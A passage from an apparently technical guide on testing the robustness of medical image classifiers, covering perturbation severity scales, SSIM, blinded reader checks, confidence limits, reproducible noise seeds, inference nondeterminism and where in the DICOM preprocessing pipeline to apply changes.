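Other two-sided families also need symmetric levels. Window widths and brightness factors should change by equal ratios, so a width of 80 HU has 64 and 100 HU as its neighbours. Window centres and rotation angles should change by equal amounts, as in ±10 HU or ±2°. Blur, compression and added noise have only one direction. Even a symmetric pair can have unequal effects, because narrowing a window clips values and widening it does not. If the measured range is asymmetric, for example from 0.80 to 1.56, the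 tester can keep the same steps and leave out 0.64.

The tester should set the severity levels before running the classifier, because adjusting them afterwards can produce almost any flip rate. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) set the levels of six new corruptions on 500 images per dataset before evaluating any model.

### Comparing levels across families

Since equal level numbers do not mean equal strength, researchers often align the scales of different families with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small matching patches of the original and the altered image:

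SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + C₁)(2σ₁₂ + C₂) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂))

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average grey levels of the two patches, σ₁² and σ₂² are their variances, and σ₁₂ is their covariance. The small constants C₁ and C₂ prevent division by zero. The first factor compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and pattern. Software averages the result over the image, and identical images score 1.

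*MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines all five of its severity levels by SSIM range. Level 1 covers values from 0.90 to 0.98, and level 5 covers 0.50 to 0.59. A binary search finds the blur, noise or other setting that produces an SSIM within each range. Some perturbations never reach level 5, however strong the setting.

Two perturbations with nearly the same SSIM can reduce a classifier's accuracy by different amounts. In *Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification of Scaphoid Fracture*, Lin, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier that detects fractures of the scaphoid, a small wrist bone, on 640 radiographs. Its accuracy was 92.0% on the unaltered images, 76.3% after blur with σ = 2 (SSIM 0.918), and 86.1% after strong JPEG compression (SSIM 0.913). The blur may have hidden more fracture lines than the compression did, or the classifier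 may have depended more on what the blur removed, and similarity scores cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Corruptions with equal SSIM values do not look equally strong to human viewers either. *RobustSpring* (2025), a benchmark for software that estimates motion and depth, uses an SSIM of 0.7 for blur and colour changes but 0.2 for noise to make the corruptions look comparably strong. In 140 comparisons, viewers' choices agreed with these settings 87% of the time on average. The viewers judged how corrupted a picture looked, so their choices don't show whether a fracture would still be visible in a medical image.

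The averaging causes a more serious problem for medical images because it can hide the loss of a small lesion. Suppose a lung nodule occupies 1% of a radiograph and a perturbation erases it, so that SSIM is 0 there and 1 everywhere else. The average is 0.99, which counts as milder than level 1 in *MedFM-Robust*, even though the nodule can no longer be diagnosed. Lin and colleagues point out that SSIM also fails for rotations and shifts because it compares pixels at the same position. A radiograph shifted sideways by a few pixels can score badly but still be perfectly readable.

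Image measures can still help catch errors. A pixel distance of zero means the perturbation didn't change the image, and a level +2 variant that differs less from the original than the level +1 variant probably indicates a programming error. SSIM can also be used to roughly align badly mismatched severity scales. But *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* found that, even after calibration with SSIM and a measure of pixel error, its own level 5 corruptions were often harsher than the standard level 5 corruptions. It concluded that levels are comparable only within one type of corruption.

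### Published scales

In 2024, Di Salvo and colleagues set five severity levels for every corruption in MedMNIST-C, choosing the values separately for each of its 12 datasets after reviewing the literature on imaging artefacts. In their example, the brightness factor rises from 1.1 at level 1 to 1.9 at level 5. They do not describe having readers check that the diagnosis was still visible. Averaged over all levels and datasets, the corruptions reduced balanced accuracy (the average accuracy over the classes) from 75.4% to 56.2% for ResNet-50, a common network, and from 78.9% to 72.0% for a vision transformer, a newer design. The comparison between the networks is informative because both received the same images, but the size of each fall is harder to interpret because some level 5 images may no longer have shown the diagnosis.

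A literature review can't show what equipment a particular clinic uses. Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI*, describe ModelAuditor, a program that uses a language model to gather details about the deployment site through questions on imaging device vendors, image compression, lighting variation and patient demographics. Two instances of the language model then debate which of 22 perturbations to use and at what settings. The resulting list gives exact parameter values, so another tester can rerun the perturbations.

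In one example with skin images, the first instance proposed JPEG qualities of 85, 95 and 100, and the second proposed 85, 75 and 65. The user had said the images were of roughly the same quality, so the final list contained 85, 90 and 95. Using the user's local knowledge was sensible, but reading the compression tables in the clinic's own files would be more reliable.

The same list included hue shifts of up to 0.15. In TorchVision, the image library that ModelAuditor uses, a shift of 0.15 rotates colours by 54° on the colour wheel, enough to make brown pigment yellow-green. Kuhn and Buettner compared the accuracy measures ModelAuditor selected with those experts chose, but they do not describe showing the altered images to dermatologists.

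They also audited a prize-winning melanoma classifier, telling the program that rural clinics would use the classifier with smartphone cameras. Modest brightness changes lowered the share of melanomas it caught from 59% to 47%. In a later test on an outside collection of skin photographs, the classifier's AUC was more than 15% lower. Those photographs differed in lighting, framing and background, so the drop supports the general warning but doesn't confirm that brightness caused it.

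Some studies still use much wider ranges. Mansur, Yadav and Mishra (2026), in *Cracks in Embeddings*, multiplied the brightness of chest radiographs by 0.3, 0.6, 1.6 and 2.2 to imitate exposure differences between scanners. The table shows how the highest factor in each study changes an image, assuming the software clips pixel values at white.

| Source | Brightness factors | Greys that turn white at the highest factor |
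|---|---|---|
| Kuhn and Buettner, skin example | 0.7 to 1.3 | Above 0.77 |
| Di Salvo and colleagues, brightening example | 1.1 to 1.9 | Above 0.53 |
| Mansur and colleagues | 0.3 to 2.2 | Above 0.45 |

On a chest radiograph, the greys above 0.45 can include the heart, the spine and a dense patch of pneumonia. At a brightness factor of 2.2, all of these may merge into one white area, so it is doubtful that the variant preserves the label. The lowest brightness factor does less permanent damage. It compresses the 256 levels of an 8-bit image into about 77, but a radiologist could recover much of the picture by brightening the display. The study's contrast factors range from 0.2 to 2.5, and the upper end raises the same doubt about the label. If the average grey is 0.5, a contrast factor of 2.5 keeps only the original greys between 0.3 and 0.7 distinct, turning darker greys black and lighter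 ones white.

*MedQ-Deg* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) used the judgment of three board-certified radiologists to set its severity levels. The radiologists viewed a continuous range of strengths for each type of degradation. They set level 1 at the highest strength that left the diagnostic features intact, and level 2 at the point where diagnosis was difficult but still feasible. They then reviewed the finished images together with the questions that the models would have to answer. About 8.3% of these image-question pairs were removed, either because the degradation had destroyed the necessary features or because the question gave away its own answer. Level 1 suits a flip test, but level 2 is riskier because a strength that still allows diagnosis in a typical image may be too strong for one with a faint finding.

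A scale based on readability can conflict with one based on real variation. In the gamma table, level +2 is within the range of the hospital group's sites, but it leaves only 29% of the contrast in very dark areas, where the edge of a collapsed lung has to be visible. The tester should drop that level for collapsed lung but may keep it for a large effusion.

### A reader check

Inspecting previews, which is how the researchers on the BraTS-GoAT study capped their severities, catches gross failures. It cannot establish that a diagnosis survives, because someone who has just seen the original knows where to look. A proper check uses readers who normally interpret such images and who do not know which ones the tester has altered. It can run as follows:

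1. Select images from different patients, with and without each finding, and make one variant of each.
2. Mix variants with unperturbed images in random order. Lock the display settings, since a radiologist who can adjust the window could undo a gamma change.
3. Ask whether the finding is present (yes, no or cannot tell) and, separately, whether the image is good enough to decide.
4. After several weeks, show each reader the other version of each image. Include some unperturbed images that the reader has already seen unperturbed.
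5. Have a panel compare the two versions of every image on which a reader's diagnosis changed, and decide whether the finding is still visible.
6. Report the results for each finding at each severity level.

*Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (2026) includes the separate question about image quality. A neuroradiologist who did not know the correct diagnoses read 30 brain MRI sequences from which the researchers had removed images, and answered with one of two types of tumour or "unsure". The neuroradiologist also recorded whether the remaining images were sufficient for a definite diagnosis. Without that question, a lucky guess on an unreadable image would count as a preserved diagnosis.

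Unperturbed images are necessary because readers make mistakes on them too. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) tried to make the opposite of a label-preserving change. They used software to paint over lesions with plausible tissue, then had specialists judge whether the finding was gone. The specialists read 212 edited and unedited images without knowing which were which. In interim results, they still reported the finding on 16 of 36 images from which the main editing tool was supposed to have erased it. But the radiologist also reported a finding on 5 of 29 unedited images that were supposed to have none, and missed 2 of 27 unedited lesions. Some of the 16 may therefore be ordinary reading errors, but without unedited images a researcher would have attributed them all to failed editing.

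The repeat readings in step 4 measure this inconsistency. Suppose a reader's diagnosis changes on 8 of 100 variants, and also on 6 of 100 unperturbed images shown twice. The perturbation then accounts for about 2 percentage points, but with samples this small the 95% interval runs from roughly −5 to +9. The panel in step 5 reduces this uncertainty by examining the individual images. Because the panel sees both versions side by side, it is more likely to find a faint lesion in the variant, so it should only settle disagreements from the blinded reading, not replace it.

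*Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2022), the largest of these reader studies, shows why step 6 matters. Ten radiologists each read the same 720 mammography exams, and each reading used a level of blur chosen at random from nine, the lowest being no blur. Each radiologist read each exam only once because a second reading would not have been independent of the first. This produced about 800 readings per level, and a statistical model separated the effect of the blur from the difficulty of the exam and the habits of the reader.

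Blur made the radiologists worse at recognising malignant microcalcifications but had no detectable effect on their reading of soft tissue lesions, such as masses. The neural networks got worse at both. Pooling the two types of lesion made radiologists and networks appear about equally sensitive to blur, which hid the difference on soft tissue. A reader check that pools les types could likewise approve a blur that hides microcalcifications. According to the study's 2020 preprint, the exams included only 30 malignant soft tissue lesions, or about 33 readings per level, so the study could have missed a modest effect on the radiologists' reading of these lesions.

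There is reason to check each severity level separately, because a milder level can affect the diagnosis even when a stronger one does not. Checking only the strongest level is reasonable for gamma, where the formula shows that contrast in dark areas falls steadily from level to level, but other changes may be less predictable. In *Early signs of cancer present in the fine detail of mammograms* (Raat and Evans, 2023), 34 radiologists judged mammograms after a filter had removed coarse structure below one of four cutoffs, measured in cycles per degree of the viewer's visual field. Overall performance fell at cutoffs of 1 and 2 but not at 0.5 or 1.5. The radiologists were giving a rapid overall impression, so these numbers may not apply to careful diagnosis.

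### How many variants the readers must see

Suppose the panel finds no changed diagnosis in 100 variants from 100 patients. If the true rate of changed diagnoses is p, the chance of seeing none in n variants is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For n = 100 this is 2.95%, or about 3%.

| Variants checked | Upper limit with no changed diagnosis | Upper limit with one changed diagnosis |
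|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 150 | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

These limits are one-sided. A two-sided 95% interval is stricter, with an upper limit of 3.6% for no changes in 100. Gurram and colleagues used a two-sided interval and required an upper limit of at most 10%. With 36 images, this allowed no failures, because zero failures would have given an upper limit of 9.7% and one failure 14.5%.

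The limits apply only to the group of images that the readers examined. If 10 of the 100 images show a collapsed lung and the diagnosis survives in all of them, the true rate of lost diagnoses for collapsed lungs could still be as high as 26%. Having ten radiologists read the same 10 images does not give 100 independent results, because a faint finding is hard for all of them to see. Checking three findings at four gamma levels, with 100 variants for each combination, takes 1,200 variants, and each additional perturbation family requires more.

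Suppose a classifier's prediction flips on 2% of the test images at one of these levels. Based on the reader check, up to 3% of variants may no longer show the original diagnosis. Lost findings could therefore account for every flip, so the 2% cannot be reported as model error. With a flip rate of 10%, about 7 percentage points would remain even if lost findings accounted for 3.

To bring the upper limit down to 0.5%, readers would have to review about 600 variants for one finding at one severity level without changing a single diagnosis. It often takes less work to have them examine the variants that flipped. A flip rate of 2% on 1,000 test images gives 20 such variants, which readers can judge in one session, mixed with originals and with variants that did not flip. If the finding has become unreadable in 12 of the 20, only the other 8 are classifier errors, and the corrected flip rate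 is 0.8%.

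## Fixed variants compared with random and worst-case ones

A flip test normally uses fixed variants because readers approve a particular change, such as gamma 1.25 on chest radiographs. If the software drew a new gamma for every run, the classifier would receive changes that no reader had checked. Other tests draw changes at random or search for the most damaging one. Their flip rates can look much higher simply because the software tried more changes on each image.

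### What fixed variants make possible

Suppose two classifiers' predictions flip on 4% and 6% of the same radiographs at gamma 1.25. Both classifiers received the same images, so the difference comes from the classifiers and their operating points. If gamma were drawn at random for each classifier, the second might have been tested on harder values. Fixed variants also let the tester list the radiographs on which only one classifier's prediction flipped.

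When a fixed variant changes the classifier's decision, anyone with the image can reproduce the result from the name of the perturbation family and the severity level. Since only one parameter changed, the cause is clear. If a random mixture of contrast, gamma and rotation had changed the decision, the developer would still have to find out which of them mattered.

Fixed levels also give a severity curve for each image. In the invented effusion example, the radiograph might score 0.66, 0.62, 0.56, 0.45 and 0.31 at gammas of 0.64, 0.80, 1, 1.25 and 1.56. With an operating point of 0.50, its classification flips between gammas of 1 and 1.25. The steady decline suggests that the score depends on how dark the image is, whereas a single dip at 1.25 would look more like chance.

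With random variants, a developer could run ten seeds (starting numbers for the random draws) and publish the best result. This isn't possible with a fixed variant such as a gamma adjustment, which has no seed. After a software update, the tester can also run the same fixed variants again and list every decision that changed. *Reproducibility* (2026), part of the documentation for the neural network library PyTorch, mentions this kind of regression testing as a benefit of deterministic computation.

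Another laboratory can rebuild most variants from a short set of formulas. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of software that outlines structures in microscopy images, defines five severity levels s with such formulas. The brightness factor is 1 + 0.12s, gamma is 1 − 0.10s and JPEG quality is 95 − 14s, so level 3 means 1.36, 0.70 and 53. The brightness and gamma formulas only brighten the image, so a two-sided test would also need formulas that darken it. The study calls all its perturbations deterministic, but they include Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 4s on the 0–255 scale. The standard deviation sets the strength of the noise but not which pixels become lighter or darker, so it is not enough to rebuild the same noisy image.

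### Making noise repeatable

A random number generator on a computer produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. One seed for the whole test set is not enough, though. The noise on the 500th image would then depend on how many numbers the software had drawn for the first 499, so removing a damaged file would change every later variant. Deriving the seed from the image identifier avoids this:

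1. Join the identifier, the perturbation family and a version label into one text, such as "image-0412, Gaussian noise, v1".
2. Apply a hash function such as SHA-256, which always turns the same text into the same large number.
3. Use part of that number as the seed of a new generator for this image alone.
4. Draw the noise, add it and save the variant in a lossless format.

The text in step 1 should leave out the severity level, so that every level uses the same noise pattern n in the formula y = x + σ × n and only the strength σ changes. If the pattern also changed between levels, an image's severity curve would mix the effect of stronger noise with the effect of a new pattern.

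Saving the image files is safer than saving only the seeds. Even with identical seeds, PyTorch does not guarantee the same results across releases or platforms, or between a CPU and a GPU. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) describes a similar problem in image-generating networks, where the output for a given seed can change with the number of images processed together. Variants made by a generative network, such as simulated low-dose CT images, therefore need saving too.

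A fixed seed makes a noise draw repeatable, but the draw is still only one sample. If an image flips under 30% of all noise patterns at some strength, a test with one saved pattern will record either a flip or no flip, and the result will be the same every time. The flip rate for a whole test set depends less on the choice of seeds. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images each flip under half of all patterns and the others never do. The expected flip rate is 5%, and different sets of seeds would mostly give between 4% and 6%.

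To judge individual images, the tester needs to try several patterns on each, with the seeds fixed in advance, and should report the share of patterns that flip the image's classification. The choice of seed can greatly change the results of small studies. In *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations*, shuffling MRI slices under three fixed seeds flipped 3.3%, 14.4% and 8.8% of one model's diagnoses. The seeds should also control only the perturbation. Each of Kalita and Singh's three seeds also determined the test images and, for some models, the training, so the spread between their runs does not isolate the effect of the noise.

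### How repeated draws inflate the count

If each random draw flips an image with probability 0.05, the chance that k independent draws flip it at least once is

1 − 0.95^k

| Draws per image | Chance of at least one flip |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 15 | 54% |
| 50 | 92% |

The calculation assumes that all images are equally sensitive. If 5% of the images flipped on every draw and the rest never did, the share with at least one flip would stay at 5% regardless of the number of draws. An average flip rate of 5% per draw could therefore mean that anywhere from 5% to 54% of images flip at least once in 15 draws.

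Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, used repeated draws to build VISFLIP, a benchmark for vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. Its medical part takes multiple-choice questions about X-rays, CT slices, retinal photographs and other images from an existing collection, after removing those that a model could answer from the text alone. For what the benchmark calls a window-level shift, the search works as follows:

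1. Ask the model the question with the original image and record the answer.
2. Draw a contrast factor and a gamma, each between 0.80 and 1.25, and apply both to the image.
3. Ask the question again and compare the answers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until one variant has changed the answer and another has not. Give up after 15 draws without a flip, or after 50 draws in all.

The draws come from a separate seeded sequence for each image, so others can reproduce the search exactly.

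Window-level shifts flipped the answers to 112 of 192 questions (58.3%) for Qwen3-VL-8B and 102 of 200 (51.0%) for Gemma-3-12B. Rotations of 1.5° to 4° flipped 57.3% of Qwen's answers and 63.0% of Gemma's, and blur flipped 44.3% and 38.5%, respectively.

These any-flip rates count a question as flipped if at least one variant changed the answer. The test data include a variant with an unchanged answer for 190 of the 192 Qwen questions and 199 of the 200 Gemma questions, so nearly every question that flipped also kept its original answer in at least one draw. If all questions were equally sensitive, a flip probability of 5.7% per draw would produce a rate of 58.3% after 15 draws, and 4.6% would produce 51.0%. The actual average probabilities per draw are probably higher because some questions are more sensitive than others, but 58.3% is still not the chance that one change of contrast and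 gamma alters an answer.

The two percentages are also a poor basis for ranking the models. The benchmark shrank large images to 1,280 pixels on the longer side for Qwen but 896 for Gemma before altering them, and the number of variants for each question depended on the model's own answers. In a separate comparison of four models on physics questions, Jung and colleagues tested every model with 15 exposure changes per question. The any-flip rates ranged from 9.6% for GPT-5.5 to 62.4% for Gemma-3-12B. Giving each model the same number of attempts makes the ranking fairer, although even the 9.6% is the rate of at least one flip in 15 attempts.

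Searching for variants that flip the classifier's answer also tends to select ones that are not label-preserving. For example, a contrast factor of 1.25 around mid-grey clips pixel values below 0.1 and above 0.9, which can hide a faint finding. Most draws will leave the finding visible, but one that hides it is especially likely to flip the answer. Checking a random sample of variants would therefore underestimate this problem, which is another reason to have readers examine the flipped ones.

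A fixed design could cover the same range by combining contrast factors of 0.80, 1 and 1.25 with gammas of the same values, which gives eight variants of each image besides the original. The any-flip rate over the eight would still exceed the rate for any one of them, unless the same images flipped every time. But every model would be tested on the same eight variants of each image, and the tester could report the flip rate for each combination.

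### What a fixed grid misses

If a finding has a single threshold and the decision is the same at two grid points, the decision cannot flip between them as long as the score only rises or only falls. If the score changes direction, the test can miss a flip. For example, with a threshold of 0.5, a radiograph could score 0.56 at gamma 1, 0.49 at gamma 1.12 and 0.53 at gamma 1.25, and a test using only gamma 1 and 1.25 would miss the change. Islam and colleagues saw monotonic effects as severity rose, but an average over many images can fall steadily while individual scores go up and down.

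The condition is more plausible for some families than for others. *MedProbCLIP* (2026) tested systems that match radiographs with written reports. Their performance fell steadily as brightness and contrast changes grew stronger, but several of them fluctuated widely between blur levels. The condition is also doubtful for JPEG compression, because each quality setting rounds the wave patterns differently. A tester can measure the problem by running 50 closely spaced settings on a random sample of images and counting the flips that the usual levels missed.

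Developers can also train a classifier on the published variants. Di Salvo and colleagues showed that adding their benchmark's corruptions to the training images makes classifiers more robust. This is a real improvement if it extends to other changes, but it may not extend far. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained networks on small everyday photographs with and without random noise. Under noise of up to 0.03 per pixel, which was within the training range, 99.1% of correct predictions stayed correct with noise training and 97.6% without it. Under noise of up to 0.12, the figures were 70.5% and 47.1%. Noise training still helped, but a test limited to the training range would have missed the sharp fall. Testers can guard against this by keeping some parameter values and whole perturbation families secret until the developer has delivered the classifier.

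A flip rate on a fixed grid does not estimate how often decisions would change in a clinic, because the grid does not show how common each setting is there. If the tester knows how common the settings are, averaging their flip rates, weighted by frequency, gives a rough estimate. In this invented example, the reference setting is gamma 1.

| Gamma | Share of the clinic's images | Flip rate | Contribution |
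|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 2% | 6% | 0.12% |
| 0.80 | 18% | 2% | 0.36% |
| 1 | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.25 | 17% | 4% | 0.68% |
| 1.56 | 3% | 12% | 0.36% |

The contributions add up to 1.5%, compared with a plain average of 6% over the four altered levels. The estimate covers only gamma differences and assumes that the clinic's patients resemble those in the test set.

### Probabilistic, adversarial and formal tests

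Three other methods drop the fixed list of settings, and each answers a different question.

| Method | Question | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed variants | Does the decision change at these settings? | Settings between and beyond them |
| Probabilistic robustness | How often is the answer correct under random changes from a stated distribution? | Rare failures, and whether the distribution matches the clinic |
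| Adversarial search | Can a search find a change within a size limit that causes an error? | Whether a better search would succeed |
| Formal verification | Can any value in an interval cause an error? | Wider intervals and other kinds of change |

Probabilistic robustness is the chance that the classifier f gives the correct label y after a random change δ to image x:

R(x, γ) = E[ I(f(x + δ) = y) ]

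I equals 1 when the prediction is correct and 0 otherwise, E is the average over the chosen distribution of changes, and γ is the largest size of change allowed, not a gamma adjustment. The result is the probability of a correct prediction in clinical use only if the distribution matches the changes that occur in clinics.

*Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the measure to images of bowel tissue in nine classes. A ResNet-18 network that was 90.7% accurate on the original images scored 62.8% under brightening, 76.8% under darkening and 40.2% under motion blur. The larger ResNet-50 had higher clean accuracy but scored only 40.7% under motion blur. The study compares these scores with clean accuracy, but it follows the protocol of Zhang and colleagues' *PRBench*, which averages only over images the model classified correctly before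 perturbation. The score without any perturbation would therefore be 100%, so the falls are larger than they appear. Unlike an ordinary flip rate, the protocol also excludes flips that start from a wrong answer.

*PRBench* also shows how much the results of adversarial search and random testing can differ. Its ordinarily trained ResNet-18 had 0% accuracy under strong attacks, but 97.6% of its correct predictions stayed correct under random noise of up to 0.03 per pixel. Harmful patterns existed for every test image, but random draws rarely produced one. The random result doesn't prove that the model would be stable in a clinic either, because independent pixel noise poorly imitates the effects of a different scanner or display.

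Formal verification can rule out errors over a whole interval, including the values between grid points. In *Verification of Medical Image Classifiers under Clinically Aligned Perturbations*, DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam added the same number β to every pixel, clipped the result, and tested whether any β between −b and b would change a correct prediction. A verifier returns a proof that none does, a counterexample, or "unknown" if it cannot decide. One of their two verifiers, α,β-CROWN, calculates lower and upper limits on the network's score for each class over the whole interval. If the lower limit for the correct class exceeds the upper limit for every other class, the prediction cannot change. If the limits are too loose to prove this, the program divides the problem into smaller parts.

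One study ran two verifiers, α,β-CROWN and Marabou, on 320 problems with chest radiographs and skin images, some with brightness shifts and some with independent changes to each pixel. The 640 runs gave 416 proofs, 145 counterexamples and 79 unknowns, although a cross-tabulation in the same study implies 406, 160 and 74. Marabou left 71 problems undecided, and α,β-CROWN resolved 68 of them.

DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam conclude that brightness shifts expose more severe failures than independent pixel changes. For one radiograph network, brightness shifts produced 23 counterexamples and pixel changes only one. But in those tests, the brightness shifts went up to 5 or 10 levels out of 255, and the pixel changes only up to 1 or 3. At equal limits, brightness shifts could not cause failures on more images than independent changes, because independent changes include shifting every pixel by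 the same amount. The larger count must therefore come from the larger limits or from cases that the verifiers failed to resolve.

The networks were also tiny, with images of 28 × 28 pixels, yet unknown results were common for the harder skin-image network. Formally verifying a full-size clinical classifier over a range of gammas is not yet a routine alternative to testing a grid of gamma values.

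### Randomness that remains

Two runs on identical input files can produce slightly different scores. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c may differ from a + (b + c), and different hardware or software may add the same numbers in a different order. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same GPU gives exactly the same result. Differences appear when something else changes, such as the batch size (the number of inputs processed together) or the GPU model. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), repeat runs on one device usually agree, but two GPU designs are not guaranteed to use the same routine.

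For an ordinary image classifier, the numerical differences are usually too small to matter. In *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026) ran a small classifier on 1,000 everyday images with two sets of calculation routines on the same processor. The raw outputs differed for every image, but no predicted label changed. On average, the outputs agreed to about 15 binary digits, or roughly one part in 30,000. *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025) likewise found no changed predictions in 10,000 trials. Such differences would flip a prediction only if its score lay almost exactly on the operating point.

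Testers can remove most of these differences by using the same machine, software versions and batch size for every run. In PyTorch they can also require deterministic algorithms and turn off the feature that times several convolution routines and picks the fastest, which may differ between runs.

Models that write their answers are harder to control because they produce text piece by piece, and one different piece can change everything after it. Many systems choose each piece at random according to its probability. Setting the "temperature" to 0 makes the model always choose the most probable piece, but LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that answers can still vary because a busy server groups requests into batches of different sizes. According to a forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 identical requests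 produced 80 different texts in one experiment, but only one text once the calculations no longer depended on batch size. Jung and colleagues reproduced all 1,040 answers in a repeated run using one question per batch and deterministic routines.

A hospital that tests a model over the internet cannot control how the server batches images, but it can resend the unperturbed image and count how often the answer changes. If 2% of answers change on a repeat and 5% change on a variant, about 3 percentage points can be attributed to the perturbation. The hospital should mix the repeats in with the variants, because the server's load may change during the day.

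To interpret an any-flip rate, the tester needs to repeat the original image as many times as there are variants. If each request has a 1% chance of returning a different answer for reasons unrelated to the image, eight variants will produce at least one flip on 7.7% of images even if the perturbations have no effect. The tester should send the original eight more times, count the images on which any repeat differs from the first answer, and compare that share with the any-flip rate for the eight variants. For a classifier that runs locally with deterministic settings, the share for the repeats should be zero, and any other result means the tester has left something uncontrolled.

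## Applying the perturbation at the right point in the pipeline

Several processing steps lie between the stored file and the classifier, and some of them undo the changes a tester wants to study. A flip test can then show perfect stability because the perturbation never reached the classifier. The tester has to know these steps and decide where among them to apply each perturbation.

### From the stored file to the model's input

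For a CT slice or a radiograph, a typical order is:

1. Read the stored pixel values from the file.
2. Apply the slope and intercept from the header, which converts CT values to HU.
3. Apply the window and clip the values outside it.
4. Invert the greys if the file stores low values as white.
5. Scale the result to 0–255 and round it to 8 bits.
6. Resize the image to the network's input size.
7. Normalise the values, for example by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation.
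8. Run the model on the resulting array of numbers, called a tensor.

According to *Pixel Transforms*, part of the documentation for highdicom, a Python library for DICOM files, steps 2 to 4 must come in this order when a file needs them. The library does not apply the window by default, because windowing discards information and is meant for human viewers.

A mistake in these steps usually produces no error message. Suppose a head CT has an intercept of −1000, so that brain tissue at 40 HU has a stored value of 1040. If the tester's software skips step 2 and applies a brain window (centre 40, width 80) to the stored values, everything above −920 HU turns white. Every head becomes a white silhouette, and moving the window centre by 10 HU makes almost no difference. The classifier would probably give nearly every patient the same answer, and those answers would never change when the window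 is shifted.

Real models often depart from the standard order. *MSK-LLaVA* (2026) describes a model for detecting fractures in radiographs whose software skips step 2 and applies the first window in the header directly to the stored values. If the header has no window, the software returns no image. Philips machines produced 97% of the radiographs in the model's internal dataset, so a file from another manufacturer with an unusual slope or intercept could come out much lighter or darker. A tester should still copy this pipeline exactly, because adding the missing step would change the system being tested.

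Resizing requires the same care. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) compared two ways of fitting ultrasound images to a network's input, using the same images and trained models. Stretching the images to the required shape made every head measurement too small and gave an average error of 49.45 mm. Keeping their proportions and padding the edges gave an average error of 16.59 mm. A tester who stretched the images would have wrongly attributed the added error to the model.

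*SysNoise* (2023) found that common software libraries decode the same JPEG file into slightly different colour values, and that accuracy drops when the library used in practice differs from the one used in training. *ML-EXray* (2021), which studied models on phones and similar devices, found that a larger mismatch, scaling the input to the wrong range, could lower accuracy by up to 20%.

### Where each perturbation belongs

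A perturbation should enter the pipeline where the real difference arises.

| Point of application | Real difference | Suitable perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Stored values or HU | Scanner calibration, exposure, dose | Shifts in HU, physically modelled noise |
| Window | Preprocessing choices | Changes of centre and width |
| 8-bit picture | Export, camera, picture software | JPEG compression, gamma, colour shifts |
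| Resized picture | Choice of resizing method | Another interpolation method |
| Normalised tensor | Errors in the model's own software | None of the clinical families |

Gamma is an example of why the last row has no clinical perturbations. Normalised values, like HU values, can be negative, and gamma does not work on negative values. Software might stop, return an invalid value, or erase the darker part of the image by clipping the negative values to zero.

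Testers should apply a window change to the stored values after converting them to HU. An exported PNG has lost both the values clipped by the original window and the fine differences within it. If a head CT was exported with a bone window 2000 HU wide, each of the 256 grey levels covers about 8 HU. A brain window from 0 to 80 HU, cut from that PNG, contains only about 10 grey levels, and brain tissue at 35 HU is about three levels from fresh blood at 60 HU. If a classifier's prediction flips on this image, it may be reacting to the coarse grey levels, which a real window change would not produce.

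The effect of blur also depends on when it is applied, because its strength is measured in pixels. On a radiograph 2,240 pixels wide, a blur with σ = 1 shrinks to σ = 0.1 when the software reduces the image to 224 pixels, so it has almost no effect. Kalita and Singh, by contrast, blurred retinal scans of 28 × 28 pixels with σ = 0.5 and then enlarged them to 224 × 224, which increased σ to about 4 pixels. A test report should therefore state both σ and the image size at which the blur was applied.

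Some models use a second input computed from the image. The model in *Training-Time Optical Priors for Wireless Capsule Endoscopy Classification* (2026) receives the picture of the gut together with a map of where blood is likely to be. The researchers applied each perturbation just before normalisation and recomputed the map from the altered picture. If they had altered only the picture, the map would not have matched it, which could not happen in use.

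### How normalisation cancels a change

Many pipelines scale each image by its own darkest and brightest pixels:

x′ = (x − min) / (max − min)

This is called min-max scaling. Another common method, per-image standardisation, uses the image's own mean μ and standard deviation σ:

x′ = (x − μ) / σ

Any brightness or contrast change without clipping has the form y = ax + b, with a above zero. It turns the mean into aμ + b and the standard deviation into aσ, so standardisation gives

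(ax + b − aμ − b) / (aσ) = (x − μ) / σ

which is the same result as before the change. In min-max scaling, a and b cancel in the same way.

If three pixels have values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, multiplying the contrast by 0.8 around mid-grey changes them to 0.26, 0.42 and 0.58. Min-max scaling then turns both sets into 0, 0.5 and 1, and standardisation turns both into −1.22, 0 and 1.22. With either method, the model receives the same input as it would without the contrast change.

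A gamma change remains after min-max scaling because it is nonlinear. At g = 1.25 the three pixels become 0.13, 0.32 and 0.53, and min-max scaling then puts the middle one at 0.47 instead of 0.50.

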